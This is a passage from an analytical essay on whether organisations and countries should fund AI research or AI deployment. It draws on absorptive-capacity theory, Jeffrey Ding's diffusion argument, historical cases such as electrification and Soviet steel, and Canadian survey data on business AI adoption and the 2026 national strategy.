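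A more general objection is that borrowing takes skill. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends on what the firm already knows. In one study they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew Pascal. Other studies found that firms that do their own research make better use of research from elsewhere. On this view, a research team is worth having even if its own inventions fail, because it can read new papers and tell which matter.

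A firm that gives up that ability may struggle to regain it. Cohen and Levinthal describe a "lockout", in which a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and never gets back in. The firm misses the signs that the field has become valuable, and by the time it notices them, catching up costs more. It also cannot rely on one expert to follow developments for everyone else, because colleagues need some background of their own to understand what the expert tells them.

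This is a good argument for keeping some expertise, but a weaker one for a large research department. Cohen and Levinthal say that firms also build absorptive capacity through manufacturing and by sending staff for advanced training, so skilled deployment engineers may provide much of it. They add that when outside knowledge takes no expertise to use, a firm's own research doesn't help it absorb that knowledge. Using a chatbot takes almost no expertise, but deciding whether a new training method would work on hospital records takes much more. Their statistical evidence is also indirect, because they test whether firms spend more on research when there is more to learn from outside, not whether the spending helps them learn.

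If one researcher in the invented example can evaluate and adapt five outside prototypes a year, borrowing 20 takes four researchers. The organisation still puts 25 systems into use, but it has two people free for training instead of six.

The value of a country's own research seems to depend on how advanced the country already is. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel model productivity growth as coming partly from new inventions and partly from imitating the world's leaders. The further behind a country is, the more there is for it to copy. At the same rate of imitation, a country with half the leaders' productivity gains nine times as much growth from copying as one with 90% of it. But imitation also requires investment, and a country with too few skilled workers may copy so slowly that it falls further behind.

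Aghion and Jaravel also review evidence from American states. Spending on research education raised growth more in states whose productivity was close to that of California, the leader, while a greater emphasis on two-year colleges did more for states further behind. Migration of skilled workers to the more advanced states accounted for nearly 40% of the effect. A lagging region that trains AI researchers may therefore lose them to more advanced regions. The evidence covers education and productivity in general, so it is only a loose guide to AI.

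The other half of the argument overstates the need to do deployment at home. The hospital in Groningen bought much of its deployment from a supplier, and a contractor who has connected the same records system at many hospitals may well do it better than any one hospital's staff.

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that firms could simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring people, paying consultants or taking over other companies. Much of the important knowledge is about a firm's own routines, and people learn it only by working there. Their argument was about developing products and manufacturing processes, but it applies well to the parts of deployment that depend on local knowledge. A contractor can build the connection to a hospital's records, but someone on the staff still has to explain why one ward records drug doses differently from the next and judge whether the contractor's work is good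 enough.

A sound starting point for most employers is to use research done elsewhere and hire mainly for deployment. They should keep a few people who can evaluate outside models, and buy the standard parts of deployment where a supplier does them well. A country has more reason to fund its own research, particularly on languages and problems that foreign companies ignore, but the case is weaker if its hospitals and firms can't deploy what is already available.

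### Questions that identify the limiting layer

Most organisations don't know how many prototypes an engineer can deploy in a year, so they can't calculate the limit as in the example, but they can look for signs of it. Economists have a similar problem working out what holds back a poor country's growth. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani use four signals to judge whether a skills shortage is the cause: high pay for skilled workers, growth that responds when the supply of skills changes, attempts to get round the shortage, and a scarcity of the industries that need those skills most. The second to fifth questions below adapt these signals to AI.

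1. Where does finished work wait? Successful prototypes that sit for months suggest a shortage of deployment staff or infrastructure. Live systems that few people open suggest that users lack time, training or interest. If engineers are waiting for something worth deploying, research is the limit.
2. Which posts are hardest to fill at the usual pay? A high premium is a sign of scarcity, although researchers' pay may reflect competition among the big AI companies more than any local need.
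3. What happened the last time a layer gained or lost people? If three researchers left and the number of systems in use didn't change, research was probably not the limit.
4. Who is working around a shortage? Researchers who spend their afternoons fixing login problems are filling in for missing deployment staff. Employees who use private chatbots may be doing so because no approved tool has reached them.
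5. Which kinds of project are missing? An organisation with dozens of standalone chatbots and nothing connected to its main records probably lacks either engineers who can make the connection or permission to use the data.
6. Would ten free prototypes help? If managers can't name the people who would deploy them, the organisation doesn't need more research.

Queues are the easiest of these signs to observe, but they can mislead. A prototype may be waiting because nobody wants it, a problem that more engineers would not solve. A short queue may mean that staff have given up submitting requests. It helps to check whether each of the five oldest items is waiting for a person, access to data, computing power, approval or a willing user. Santos and Hani stress that skills are the constraint only when they are scarcer than the other things that production needs, so a project's eight-month wait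 for access to data does not justify hiring another engineer.

The answers also go out of date as the organisation acts on them. In the strict case of the invented example, moving each of the first 25 people from research to engineering adds half a system a year. Moving a 26th reduces output because the organisation then has too few prototypes.

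## What earlier technologies show about invention without wide adoption

Historians have traced steam power, machine tools, chemicals, electricity and computers from invention to their full effect on an economy, which nobody can yet do for AI. In several of these cases, one country led in invention and another gained more from the results. The cases are few and open to dispute, but they are some of the best evidence on whether a country should fund researchers or the engineers who apply their work.

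### Two theories of technological leadership

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country pulls ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, even if another country invented it. He disagrees with the many scholars of international politics who explain the rise of great powers by "leading sectors", meaning new, fast-growing industries such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the nineteenth. In their account, a country that invents the key products and keeps its rivals out earns monopoly profits, which pay for its rise.

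The journal *Asia Policy* published four reviews of Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, along with his reply (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The two theories differ on four points.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the inventor still has a monopoly | Decades later, once many industries have changed how they work |
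| Where the advantage lies | Inventing first and keeping the invention at home | Adopting faster and more widely than rivals |
| Which industries grow | A few new ones | Many, including old ones |
| Which skills matter | Those of the best experts in the new industry | Those of a large number of ordinary engineers |

Ding puts most weight on the last row. He thinks a country needs education and training that widen the supply of engineers for a given technology. Mechanics' institutes provided this through evening lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, as universities did through computer science degrees in the late twentieth century. For AI, the leading-sector theory implies funding the research layer, while Ding's theory implies funding the deployment layer.

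*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) separates two abilities that national rankings tend to merge. Innovation capacity is the ability to produce new technologies first, and diffusion capacity is the ability to spread technologies widely, wherever they come from. A country has a diffusion deficit when its diffusion capacity is well below its innovation capacity. Anyone who judges such a country by its patents, scientific papers and research budget will expect too much of it. Ding's historical examples are the Soviet Union, which had a deficit, and the United States before the First World War, which had the reverse. He also applies the idea to present-day China, which is more controversial.

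### German dyes and American chemical engineers

The United States became the most productive economy of the early twentieth century, even though Germany dominated the new chemical industry before the First World War. German universities led the world in chemistry, and many ambitious American chemists still went there for their doctorates. In 1913, German firms made over 85% of the world's dyes. If dominating a new industry were enough, as the leading-sector theory suggests, Germany should have become the most productive economy.

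Meanwhile, Americans had turned chemistry into something ordinary engineers could apply. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began a course in chemical engineering in 1888, and in 1915 Arthur D. Little, a Boston consultant, gave the discipline its organising idea of "unit operations". A sugar refinery, a paper mill and an oil refinery make different products, but each relies on a small set of standard steps such as heating, filtering, evaporating and distilling, so a student who had learned the steps could work in any of these plants.

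German firms usually paired a research chemist with a mechanical engineer. This worked well for inventing new dyes, but it didn't create a profession whose members could carry chemical methods from one industry to another. Ding argues that this is why Germany's lead in laboratory chemistry gave it a dominant dye industry but didn't make it the overall leader in productivity.

American machine tools, powered machines such as lathes that cut or shape metal, spread in a similar way. Factories used them to make parts so nearly identical that any one would fit any product, so workers no longer had to spend time filing each part by hand. Economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963) describes how a few specialist firms solved a problem for one customer and then sold the solution to others. Methods that began in gun-making passed to sewing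 machines, then to bicycles and cars. In 1862, for example, Brown & Sharpe built a milling machine for a musket maker to cut the grooves in drills, and manufacturers of many other metal goods soon bought the same machine.

The makers of sewing machines and bicycles did not each need a team to invent machine tools, because their suppliers' engineers had already encountered most of their problems elsewhere. This matters for workforce planning because a count of deployment staff that left out suppliers would have missed much of what made American industry productive.

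None of this proves that engineers made the difference, because the United States also had a huge domestic market, cheap raw materials and millions of immigrants. A factory owner who can sell 100,000 identical sewing machines has more reason to buy machine tools than one who can sell 5,000, so some of the demand for engineers was a result of American growth as well as a cause of it.

### Forty years from power station to productive factory

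Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1919. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration. He used the slow adoption of electric motors to explain why computers had done little for productivity by then.

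Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) explains why factories took so long to make full use of electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. At first, owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and finally they put a motor on every machine.

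Only the last arrangement let them redesign the factory. Without overhead shafts, the building no longer needed heavy ceilings or several floors packed around the engine. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, install cranes and better lighting, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Most of the gain came from these changes, so if you had asked factory owners in 1905 whether they had "adopted electricity", you would have learned little about how much they were getting from it. Economists now call this pattern, in which costs come first and benefits much later, the productivity J-curve.

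Electrifying factories required people who could redesign them around the new motors, but a shortage of these people was only one cause of the delay. Electricity was expensive until large power stations and wider networks lowered its price. Many owners also had working steam plants in sound buildings, so it made sense to wait until the plants wore out. Training twice as many electrical engineers in 1895 would have done little to speed up electrification at a mill whose shafts would last another 20 years.

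### Soviet steel and Japanese computers

In the 1950s Soviet engineers helped pioneer continuous casting. Steelworks had traditionally poured liquid steel into moulds, let it harden into ingots, then reheated the ingots and rolled them into slabs. Continuous casting draws a slab directly out of a cooled mould, which saves energy and wastes less metal. In 1980 the Soviet Union still cast only 10.7% of its steel this way, compared with 59% in Japan.

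Soviet industry lagged in more than steel. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding quotes a 1969 Central Intelligence Agency assessment that compared the technology Soviet industry actually used with that of the United States and Western Europe. The assessment found the Soviet average lower in every major branch of industry, eight years after the Soviet Union had put the first person into space.

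The usual explanation is that Soviet factory managers had little incentive to install new equipment. They earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and installation meant stopping production. If the equipment worked, planners raised the next year's target, so managers took the risk and kept little of the reward. Unlike Japanese steelmakers, Soviet ones also had no cheaper rivals who would take their customers if they ignored continuous casting.

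Soviet factories and the research institutes that developed new processes for them also worked under separate plans and budgets. An institute could meet its plan by delivering a design, and nobody there had to make it work at a distant steelworks. AI projects often have a similar gap between a prototype and a working system, but in the Soviet Union it existed across the whole economy.

By the 1960s the Soviet Union was graduating far more engineers each year than the United States, but this did not make up for managers who had good reasons to keep their old equipment. A government that reads Ding as advice simply to train more engineers should consider this example. A hospital would have a similar problem with AI if it hired a capable deployment team but judged each ward only on this month's waiting times.

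The steel figures also can't represent a country's overall diffusion capacity, because continuous casting is a process for one industry rather than a general-purpose technology. The United States cast only about a fifth of its steel this way in 1980, closer to the Soviet share than to Japan's. American steelmakers had large old plants, much as mill owners had sound steam engines. The CIA's broader comparison is more useful.

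Japan is Ding's best case against the leading-sector theory. In the 1980s its firms dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Computers then spread faster and further through the American economy than through Japan's, especially in services, and the United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Wei and Solingen, two of the reviewers, value the case because the leading-sector theory predicted a change of leadership and none came. Ding also tests the link between software training and computer use across a wider group of countries.

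David Kang, another reviewer, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up because it had far fewer people than the United States and could match total American output only with a much higher income per person. Ding replies that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together. On that measure Japan was a serious challenger in the early 1990s, when its income per person was about 85% of the American level and its total output was 71%. Kang's point holds for total output, but Japan could have taken the lead in productivity whatever its population, and it did not.

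Kang's other objection is harder to dismiss, and Ding's reply does not address it. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019, which Kang attributes to a complacent political system that avoided reform. A country that resists change in general will probably also be slow to reorganise its offices around computers. If so, the slow spread of computers would be partly a result of Japan's wider problems, and more software engineers might not have solved them.

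Japan was far ahead in spreading continuous casting but behind in spreading computers, so a country can't assume that success with one technology will carry over to the next. A country with a good record in industrial robots, for instance, would still need to measure how many workplaces routinely use AI systems.

### Engineers and patents in American counties

Statistical studies can compare hundreds or thousands of places, where Ding has a handful of countries. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney (2020), in *Engineering Growth*, asked whether American counties with more engineers in 1880 were richer in 2000. They had data for 1,905 counties. In simplified form, they estimated:

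income in 2000 = constant + e × engineers in 1880 + p × patents in 1890–1910 + other factors

The coefficients e and p measure how much more income goes with a higher density of engineers or patents when the other factors in the equation stay the same. Those factors include literacy, schooling, lawyers, doctors, railways, manufacturing, slavery and geography.

Counties that were already on their way to becoming rich might have attracted engineers, making the engineers a result of growth and not its cause. To deal with this, the study uses the Morrill Act of 1862, which funded new colleges for agriculture and mechanics. Reformers had pushed for these "land-grant" colleges on principle, and local employers had shown little demand for them. Counties closer to a college had more engineers in 1880, so the study could compare counties whose engineer numbers differed because of the colleges.

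This works only if the colleges raised incomes mainly through engineers. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney found that distance from a college did not predict the number of lawyers or doctors, or the amount of manufacturing before the Act. Their result was almost the same when they dropped the counties that contained a college. Agricultural research at the colleges could still have raised local incomes, although a separate study found that this benefit faded after about 20 years.

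Counties with one standard deviation more engineers, a typical difference between counties, had an estimated income about 11% higher 120 years later. Only about 15% of this effect came through patents, so most of the benefit probably came from engineers helping local firms adopt technology. Counties with more engineers did later use more machinery.

One standard deviation more patents also went with about 11% more income, so the study gives no reason to rank engineers above inventors. An earlier draft by Maloney and Valencia Caicedo had a larger gap, with 16% for engineers and 10% for patents. The published version, Maloney and Valencia Caicedo (2022), has 10% for engineers and uses patents only as a control. The comparison is also not quite fair, because the researchers had no equivalent of the land-grant colleges for patents, so the patent figure may include some counties that patented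 more because they were already prospering.

Literacy had by far the largest association, with one standard deviation higher literacy going with 51% more income, though this estimate again does not separate cause from effect. The figure surely reflects other factors too, even with slavery among the controls, because literacy in 1880 closely followed the history of slavery and public schooling. It is still a useful check on any plan that counts only specialists, since the reading public of 1880 corresponds roughly to AI users.

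### Late arrival and shallow use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. For each technology in each country, Comin and Mestieri measure the adoption lag, which is the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival, and the intensity of use after it arrived, allowing for income. The average lag was 42 years, and the average intensity in non-Western countries was 47% of the Western level.

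The same data can reveal both because a late start and shallow use change the shape of a growth curve in different ways. In simplified form, the curve is:

ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − v − D)

Here t is the current year, v is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag, and b and c are the same for every country. The term a is higher in countries that use the technology more intensively. Use grows fastest just after a technology arrives, so a steep curve suggests that adoption began recently. A lower value of a shifts the whole curve down without changing its shape.

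Suppose a technology is invented in 1900 and c equals 1, so that use is proportional to the number of years since adoption. Country A adopts it in 1910 and country B in 1940, and both use it equally intensively. In 1950, A has had it for 40 years and B for 10, so B's use is a quarter of A's. By 2000, A has had it for 90 years and B for 60, so B's use is two thirds of A's. If country C had also adopted it in 1910 but used it half as intensively as A, its use would be half of A's in every year. In this model, the relative gap caused by late adoption shrinks over time, but the relative gap caused by less intensive use does not.

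Over the two centuries, poor countries began to receive new technologies much sooner, but they fell further behind rich countries in how intensively they used them. The average income of Western countries was 1.9 times that of the others in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in lag and intensity alone multiplied the income gap by 2.9, about three quarters of the actual increase. According to the published version (Comin and Mestieri, 2018), late arrival explains a significant part of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

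The finding is a good reason to measure how deeply people use AI as well as how soon they get it, but it does not test Ding's theory. Lag and intensity both describe adoption, so the study does not compare adoption with invention. Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan are also all in the Western group, so the main result does not concern the contests between them. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity differed. In their model, taxes, interest groups, a lack of credit or a lack of roads for cars could reduce intensity as easily as a shortage of engineers could.

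In *Technology Spillover through Trade and TFP Convergence* (2007), Jakob Madsen estimates that foreign knowledge accounted for 93% of productivity growth over the past century. He studied 16 industrial countries over 135 years and measured each country's foreign knowledge by its trading partners' patents, giving more weight to partners from which it imported more.

Madsen's figure strongly supports borrowing other countries' research, if the measure is sound. Patents, trade and productivity all rose over the period, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of any one. The result also describes a typical industrial country, and most such countries are so small that nearly every invention comes from abroad. The countries that supplied the knowledge still had to pay for research, and the figure does not show how many skilled people the borrowers needed to use that knowledge.

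### Objections to Ding's reading

In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said he asks how new technology produced Britain's economic lead, if technology was the main cause. He described this question as narrower than why Britain became a great power. His cases cannot establish that technology was the main cause.

The Soviet Union had economic problems besides its weak adoption of new technology, including a heavy defence burden, little foreign competition and many other faults in its planning system. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, William Easterly and Stanley Fischer (1995) attribute the slowdown in growth mainly to the country's continued investment in machines that could not easily replace workers, so that each new machine added less output than the one before. They estimate that productivity growth stayed roughly constant. A diffusion deficit can explain why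 Soviet industry was less efficient than American industry, but it may not explain why Soviet growth slowed.

Innovation and diffusion also tend to go together. Britain led in both inventing and using steam engines, and the United States led in both innovation and diffusion for much of the twentieth century. American counties with more engineers also had more patents. We can tell which mattered more only from cases where a country did much better at one than the other. The main examples are the Soviet Union, Japan, and the contest between Germany and the United States. Three cases are very few to judge from, since the countries differed in many other ways.

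Another weakness is that "engineer" means something different in each study. The 1880 American census let people describe their own occupation, and Valencia Caicedo and Maloney accept that some of its engineers had no advanced training. For their international comparison, they count graduates of domestic universities instead. Ding's British engineers include men who learned at evening lectures, while his American software engineers have degrees. In his reply to the reviewers, Ding says the form of training has changed but its function has not. This is reasonable, but it leaves him free to decide which kind of training counts after he knows the outcome. Wei and Solingen wanted him to specify in advance what distinguishes a good training system from a bad one, so that he would not infer a system's success from the outcome.

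Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, makes a similar complaint that governments have to decide before they know which technologies will turn out to have uses everywhere, as electricity did. Ding points to researchers who try to identify general-purpose technologies early, for example by counting how many fields have patents that mention them. Drezner's objection has less force for AI than for most new technologies, because AI models already do useful work in many industries.

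Drezner also doubts that politicians will act on a theory whose benefits arrive decades later. The history of the land-grant colleges partly supports him. For years after 1862 they had few students, and enrolment at some of them fell. When Ohio opened its college, Miami University, an older public university in the state, had to close its college department for about 12 years for lack of students. An official reviewing the programme in 1875 might well have recommended ending it. By 1900, however, the colleges were producing 76% of the country's new mechanical engineers and 63% of its new civil and electrical engineers. Most of the Act's supporters had not planned to train engineers, so this result does not show that Congress had unusual foresight.

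Ding suggests that governments may neglect diffusion because its benefits are spread among many people across many industries, who have little reason to organise. Support for a leading sector, by contrast, goes to a few firms that will lobby for it. A minister can expect thanks from an AI laboratory that receives a large grant, but probably not from 3,000 small firms that each find it slightly easier to hire a technician.

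Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks how governments know that a technology has spread. Officials tend to count installations, but installed machines can stand idle or fall into disrepair. Seow retells a Russian story in which craftsmen fit tiny horseshoes to a mechanical flea from England, a feat that leaves it unable to dance. One of the craftsmen later tries to warn the tsar that Russian soldiers are ruining their muskets by cleaning them with brick dust, but the message never arrives. An AI strategy that reports how many chatbots were launched, but not how many still work a year later, repeats the mistake of counting installations.

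These objections weaken Ding's larger claim, that diffusion decides which country leads the world, more than the lesson for workforce planning. A planner needs only the narrower conclusion that inventions bring little to a country whose firms can't or won't use them. The German, Soviet and Japanese cases all support this, whatever else went wrong in each country. But these cases don't show how many engineers a country needs for each researcher, and no ratio from 1913 or 1980 would transfer to AI.

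### Whether AI will take as long as electricity

New technologies reach most countries much faster than they used to. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of the fall may be an illusion, because no technology invented after 2000 has existed long enough to have a 50-year lag. But the trend fits everyday experience. In 1994, Vietnam had as many personal computers per person as the United States had 14 years earlier, while anyone there with a phone can now try a new chatbot soon after its release.

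Intensity of use has changed less. Developing economies still use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The gap has widened over time for older technologies, but Fink and colleagues see early signs that it is closing for those dating from after 2000. Digital tools may spread more evenly because they need less dedicated equipment, but a trend based on so few years could easily reverse.

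Most workplaces already have the computers, phones and networks that AI needs, so AI has passed the stage that delayed electricity longest. The later stage, changing how work is done, looks more like electricity's. An employer who gives staff a chatbot but leaves the work unchanged resembles the mill owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the rest of the mill as it was. In Singapore, three quarters of workers use AI but a far smaller share of small firms have adopted it, which suggests that many workplaces are at this point.

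Reorganising an office should still take less time than rebuilding a factory. A hospital can change how it writes its letters without waiting for a building to wear out, and a supplier can update software for a thousand customers in one night. Old records systems, safety approvals and staff habits take longer to change, and some hospitals keep a records system for as long as mills kept their engines.

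Wei and Solingen ask whether AI may differ from every earlier technology because it can replace workers quickly and drive its own adoption. AI systems can already write much of the software that connects them to an organisation's records, whereas an electric motor could not design the factory around it. If AI systems take over a large part of that work, the 40 years from Edison's power station to the factories of the 1920s will be a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take. The history of electrification would then be useful mainly for showing what delayed it: the price of power, equipment too good to scrap, and managers who had not yet worked out a better factory layout.

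## Countries where AI research ran ahead of use: Canada, and the dispute over China

Commentators often describe Canada and China as better at AI research than at using AI. To test this, a planner has to compare each country's research and everyday use of AI with those of similar countries, using the same definitions throughout. If use does lag, the planner then has to find out why, because firms may have reasons for not using AI that more engineers wouldn't change. Canada publishes enough data to attempt this, but there is much less evidence on China, and it is older.

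### Canada's bet on researchers

In 2017 Canada became the first country with a national AI strategy. The government gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto, to attract and keep leading researchers, train more graduates and build up three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. None of the strategy's main goals concerned how many ordinary businesses used AI.

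The plan built on Canada's strength in research. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, three of the most influential researchers in the field, had done much of their important work there. CIFAR's programme of research chairs has since funded more than 150 people, according to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Government of Canada published in June 2026. Canada also has Cohere, one of the few companies that develop advanced general-purpose models.

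The government admits that the benefits have often gone elsewhere, since nearly 70% of Canadian-led startups end up headquartered abroad. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Toronto think tank, finds strong research output but weak commercialisation. It adds that Canadians are among the world's most frequent users of generative AI, which produces text or images, but their employers have been slower to adopt it.

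### From 6% to 19% of businesses in two years

Statistics Canada asks businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months. In spring 2024, 6.1% said they had. The share rose to 12.2% a year later and 19.2% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026).

The figures come from the Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, an online questionnaire. The agency groups business locations that have employees by region, industry and size, draws a random sample from each group, and weights the answers to represent all such businesses. In 2026, 9,251 of the 21,105 locations sampled replied, a response rate of 44%. With a sample that large, a seven-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The survey covers business conditions in general, so a lack of interest in AI probably didn't stop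 many firms from replying.

AI use varied widely by industry, location and age of business. In information and cultural industries, 42.3% of businesses used AI, compared with 9.2% in construction and 4.5% in agriculture, forestry and fishing. Urban businesses were about twice as likely to use it as rural ones. A quarter of businesses between three and ten years old used AI, compared with 15.0% of those over 20 years old. The older businesses may have more old systems and habits to replace.

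There are also some signs of deeper use. Among businesses that used AI, the share with AI-based decision systems rose from 5.7% to 13.7% in a year. That is an increase from about 0.7% to 2.6% of all businesses. The share is still small, but it grew much faster than AI use overall.

### Why another survey finds 45%

The Canadian Federation of Independent Business, a lobby group for small and medium-sized firms, puts the figure far higher. Its *AI Adoption and Workforce Training Investment in Canada* (2026) reports that 45% of businesses use generative AI to complete tasks.

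Most of the difference probably comes from what the two surveys asked. CFIB asked how often a business used generative AI, and counted every business that used it at least once a year. A plumber who asked a chatbot to reword one letter to a customer would count, but could reasonably tell Statistics Canada that the business did not use AI to deliver its services.

The samples also differ. CFIB surveyed 1,683 businesses, apparently its own members, while Statistics Canada sampled businesses across the economy. CFIB also left out respondents who didn't know the answer, which raises the percentage if many of them were not using AI.

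CFIB published its survey in April 2026 but collected the answers between April and June 2025, so its 45% should be compared with the official 2025 figure of 12.2%, not with 19.2%. Only 19.1% of the AI users in the 2025 official survey, or about 2% of all businesses, said they used large language models. Some others may have ticked "chat bots" or "text analytics" to describe the same kind of tool. Even so, a planner can treat the CFIB figure as a rough estimate of the share of businesses where somebody has tried generative AI, and the official figure as closer to the share where AI is part of the work.

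### The comparison with Europe

In the June strategy, ministers argued that Canada had fallen well behind. They wrote that only about 8% of its small and medium-sized businesses had adopted AI, compared with 29–42% in the leading Nordic countries, 26% in Germany and 18% in France.

The 8% is hard to reconcile with the strategy's figure of 12% for all businesses. Ministers also wrote that micro, small and medium-sized firms make up 99% of Canadian businesses. If 8% of those firms used AI, the overall rate could be no higher than about 9%, even if every large business used it. The two figures must come from different surveys or different questions, and the government gives no source for the 8%.

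BTA's *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI*, a news agency report on data from the European Union's statistics office, Eurostat, gives 2025 AI use rates of 42% for Denmark, 37.8% for Finland and 35% for Sweden. These figures cover all firms with ten or more employees, so ministers compared only Canada's smaller firms with a European group that included the largest companies. According to Statistics Sweden's *Artificiell intelligens i Sverige 2025*, the Swedish survey counts a firm if it uses any one of a list of AI technologies.

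Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticised the comparison soon after the launch. In *Outdated Data and Dubious Comparisons* (2026), he pointed out that the sources for the European figures carry a warning against this kind of use. The warning appears in the G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which Canada sponsored during its G7 presidency.

Geist also argues that Canada's rate looks low because its survey includes businesses with one to four employees, which are less likely to adopt AI. But in the 2026 results, the rate for those businesses was 19.9%, slightly above the national average, so leaving them out would lower Canada's figure a little.

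The wording of the survey question probably matters more. When the US Census Bureau changed its survey in November 2025 to ask about AI in any business function, the reported American rate rose from single digits to between 17% and 20%. Canada's survey still asks only about AI used in producing goods or delivering services, so a firm that uses AI in its accounts department could answer no.

Canada's AI adoption rate, 19.2% in spring 2026, is close to the 20% that Eurostat reported for the European Union in 2025. Canada probably trails the Nordic countries, but nobody can say by how much, because rewording a survey question can roughly double a country's rate. The evidence doesn't support the claim by the Prime Minister's Office that Canada is among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale. A ranking cited in the C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Is Not Rocket Science* put Canada 20th among the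 wealthy OECD countries, but it used data from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Ministers also described 12% as the rate "today" when the newer figure was 19.2%. Geist says Statistics Canada released the newer figure days before the launch on 4 June. The agency's full analysis is dated a week after the launch.

Canada is research-heavy in the sense that its standing is much higher in AI research than in business use of AI, though its business use looks ordinary for a rich country and is growing quickly.

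### What stops Canadian firms from using AI

In 2026, 13.4% of Canadian businesses named privacy or cybersecurity as a barrier to using AI, and 10.6% named cost. Statistics Canada's article gives no national figure for a lack of skilled workers, but the share must be below 10.6%, because cost was the second most common barrier. Far more businesses, 40.0%, said AI was not relevant to them.

The barrier figures may look small partly because 40.0% of firms had already ruled AI out. If none of those firms named a barrier, about 22% of the rest named privacy and security, and about 18% named cost.

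Ministers instead called low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on deeper use, citing a survey that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust in AI. In the same document, they also cited a finding that 78% of non-adopting firms didn't see how AI would benefit what they sell, and described this as a "translation problem". According to Geist, the 78% applies to businesses with no plans to adopt AI, and only 8.1% of that group mentioned privacy and security. He concludes that most firms that don't adopt AI lack a convincing use for it.

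A roofing firm with three employees that answered "not relevant" may have looked at AI and correctly decided that it would save little time. Another firm may have given the same answer because it has no idea what AI could do for it. The survey doesn't distinguish these cases, but a few results suggest that the second group is sizeable. Only 21.3% of businesses with 100 or more employees called AI irrelevant, compared with 41.4% of those with one to four. Large firms have more office work, but they also have more people whose job is to look for uses for AI.

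*Canada Should Harness Its AI Advantage, Not Squander It* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank with a Canadian centre, notes that workers in administrative, creative and educational jobs already use generative AI. So a builder who sees no use for it on site may still employ someone who could use it for quotes and invoices.

Some firms may also use AI without calling it that. The strategy describes a Saskatchewan farmer, Jonathan Adams, who spreads fertiliser according to a soil map from a company that ministers present as a Canadian AI success. A farmer like him might easily answer no to a question about AI, and agriculture has the lowest rate in the survey.

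A shortage of skills explains part of the gap, and perhaps a larger part than firms realise. The shortage was most common in information and cultural industries, where 20.9% of businesses reported it, and these industries also use AI the most. Firms probably discover that they need engineers only after they have started a project. A wholesaler that has never considered AI has no reason to report a shortage of people to install it, but the person who could show the wholesaler a worthwhile use would also belong to the deployment layer.

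Among businesses that use AI, larger ones are much more likely to hire for AI skills or bring in outside help. Of those with 100 or more employees, 68.1% had trained existing staff because of AI, 32.8% had hired people with AI skills and 30.2% had used consultants or vendors. Of those with one to four employees, only 8.2% had hired for AI skills and 10.7% had used consultants or vendors. A business that small can rarely justify employing an AI engineer, so it needs to be able to hire someone with deployment skills for a few days.

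On this evidence, more researchers would do little to raise businesses' use of AI. The more likely limits are low demand from firms and a lack of people who can find a use for AI in a particular trade and make it work there.

### "AI for All" and its money

The 2026 strategy, "AI for All", shifts Canada's focus to using AI. Its main target is to raise business adoption to 60% by 2034. It also aims to help create up to 250,000 jobs through adoption by 2031.

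The plan includes more than C$2.3 billion in new spending, according to CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026), a repost of a *Globe and Mail* article. The plan's main commitments add up to about that amount.

| Commitment | C$ million | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund | 700 | Cheaper computing for smaller firms building AI products |
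| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | 500 | Adoption and commercialisation, through regional agencies |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | 500 | Investment in promising AI companies |
| First "AI mission" | 200 | Projects to improve health |
| Health data platforms | 200 | Linking and standardising health data |
| National AI institutes | 130 | Turning research into companies |
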